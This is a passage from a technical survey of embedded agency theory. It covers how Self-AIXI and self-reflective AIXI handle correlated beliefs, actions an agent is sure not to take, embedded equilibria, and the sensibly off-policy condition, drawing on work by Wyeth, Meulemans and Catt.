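The correlation also makes less difference to predictions than the theorem suggests. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares two formats for mixtures of programs with a reflective oracle, a single mixture over whole histories and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures for policies and environments. Each format gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, because the separate mixture over environments includes an environment that responds to each action exactly as the single mixture predicts. An agent with separate beliefs can therefore learn to predict its twin too, again by treating the correlation as an effect of its action. Wyeth concludes that the choice of format is mainly an inductive bias, which affects what the agent expects before it has much data.

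### Actions the agent is sure not to take

An evidential agent can't use P(e | a) if it is certain that it won't take a, and an agent that predicts itself well may become nearly certain of that. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. The mixture meets this requirement if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

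The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but they may depend on very unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is 99.9% sure that it lives in a universe where both twins cooperate. When it considers defecting, that universe drops out, because nobody defects in it. The value of defecting depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. There are at least three possibilities for what that 0.1% consists of:

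| Remaining hypothesis | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both twins defect | 3 | 1 |
| Both twins toss coins | 2.999 | 3 |
| The agent defects and the twin cooperates | 3 | 5 |

The agent cooperates only in the first case. The second case uses the random universe that Meulemans and colleagues propose to satisfy their condition, and this makes the agent defect by a narrow margin. All three sets of beliefs give almost the same prediction of what will happen.

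The definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium has the same gap. If both twins are certain to cooperate, no one observes what happens when one defects. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a series of models in which both twins defect with a small probability that shrinks to zero. The twins make the same move in every model, so one twin's defection always indicates that the other defects too. A series in which the twins made independent mistakes would converge to the same behaviour but imply that defecting has a payoff of 5.

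They propose a second concept, the "embedded equilibrium", which doesn't leave this to each agent. All the agents know a distribution over the universes that are possible given facts such as genetic kinship or a designer's decision to run the same program twice. When an agent considers an action that its policy rules out, it uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. Players in a repeated game come close to this kind of behaviour if they all share the same mixture. Like the causal graph in CDT, the distribution determines what else would be different if the agent acted differently. Someone has to supply it, because the probabilities of the actual behaviour don't determine it.

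Meulemans and colleagues offer their approach as an alternative to logical counterfactuals, which Soares and Fallenstein needed to reason about outputs an algorithm can't produce. An embedded agent doesn't know which program it is running, so it doesn't have to suppose anything impossible to ask which universes contain an agent that defects. The answer is informative only while the agent has well-founded doubts about itself. Once it can predict its own choice, it is in the same position as in the 0.1% case.

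More experience doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that never defects gets no data about defecting, just as AIXI gets none about a lever it never pulls. The problem can be worse for an embedded agent. AIXI avoids that lever only if it thinks the lever itself gives low reward, but an embedded agent may also avoid it because pulling it would be a sign of living in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exploration such as Thompson sampling, which they have not yet adapted to agents with correlated beliefs.

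### Agents that doubt their future choices

Agents that plan only a few steps ahead have a further problem with untaken actions, because they rely on predictions of their own later behaviour. Wyeth gives an example he credits to a researcher who goes by Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a probability of only 0.4 of swimming once it has jumped in, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would swim.

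Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI excludes such cases with a condition called "sensibly off-policy". It concerns the gap between the best value the agent could achieve and the value it expects given its predictions of itself. On average, this gap may be only slightly larger after an action the agent doesn't take than after the one it does, by at most about 11% with a discount factor of 0.9. Wyeth objects that this amounts to knowing you would swim without ever having jumped in, which essentially assumes the conclusion.

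Catt and colleagues had conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes satisfy the condition, apart from some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They constructed a computable environment and a universal computer with which an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. In the island example, looking two steps ahead would be enough, since the agent would then plan to jump and swim. But any fixed limit is too short for some longer chains of decisions. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes doesn't need the condition.

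Wyeth nevertheless prefers an agent that looks one step ahead, because an agent that plans its whole future assumes that it will control all its later actions. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there.

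Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle, and predicts its own later actions as it predicts any other events. It takes the action with the highest expected reward given the history and that action. The mixture never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives some of these probabilities very low.

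Random faults can help here because they sometimes make the agent take actions it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring by accident, and programs with access to the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the faults. Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates for all its actions then become accurate, so in the long run it chooses nearly as well as possible whenever no fault overrides its choice.

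In Wyeth's model, the faults depend only on actions and percepts. If hidden radiation both caused the faults and reduced the rewards, actions that mostly happened by accident would look worse than they are.

Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal in deterministic environments if its beliefs give enough weight to the combination of the true environment and its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.
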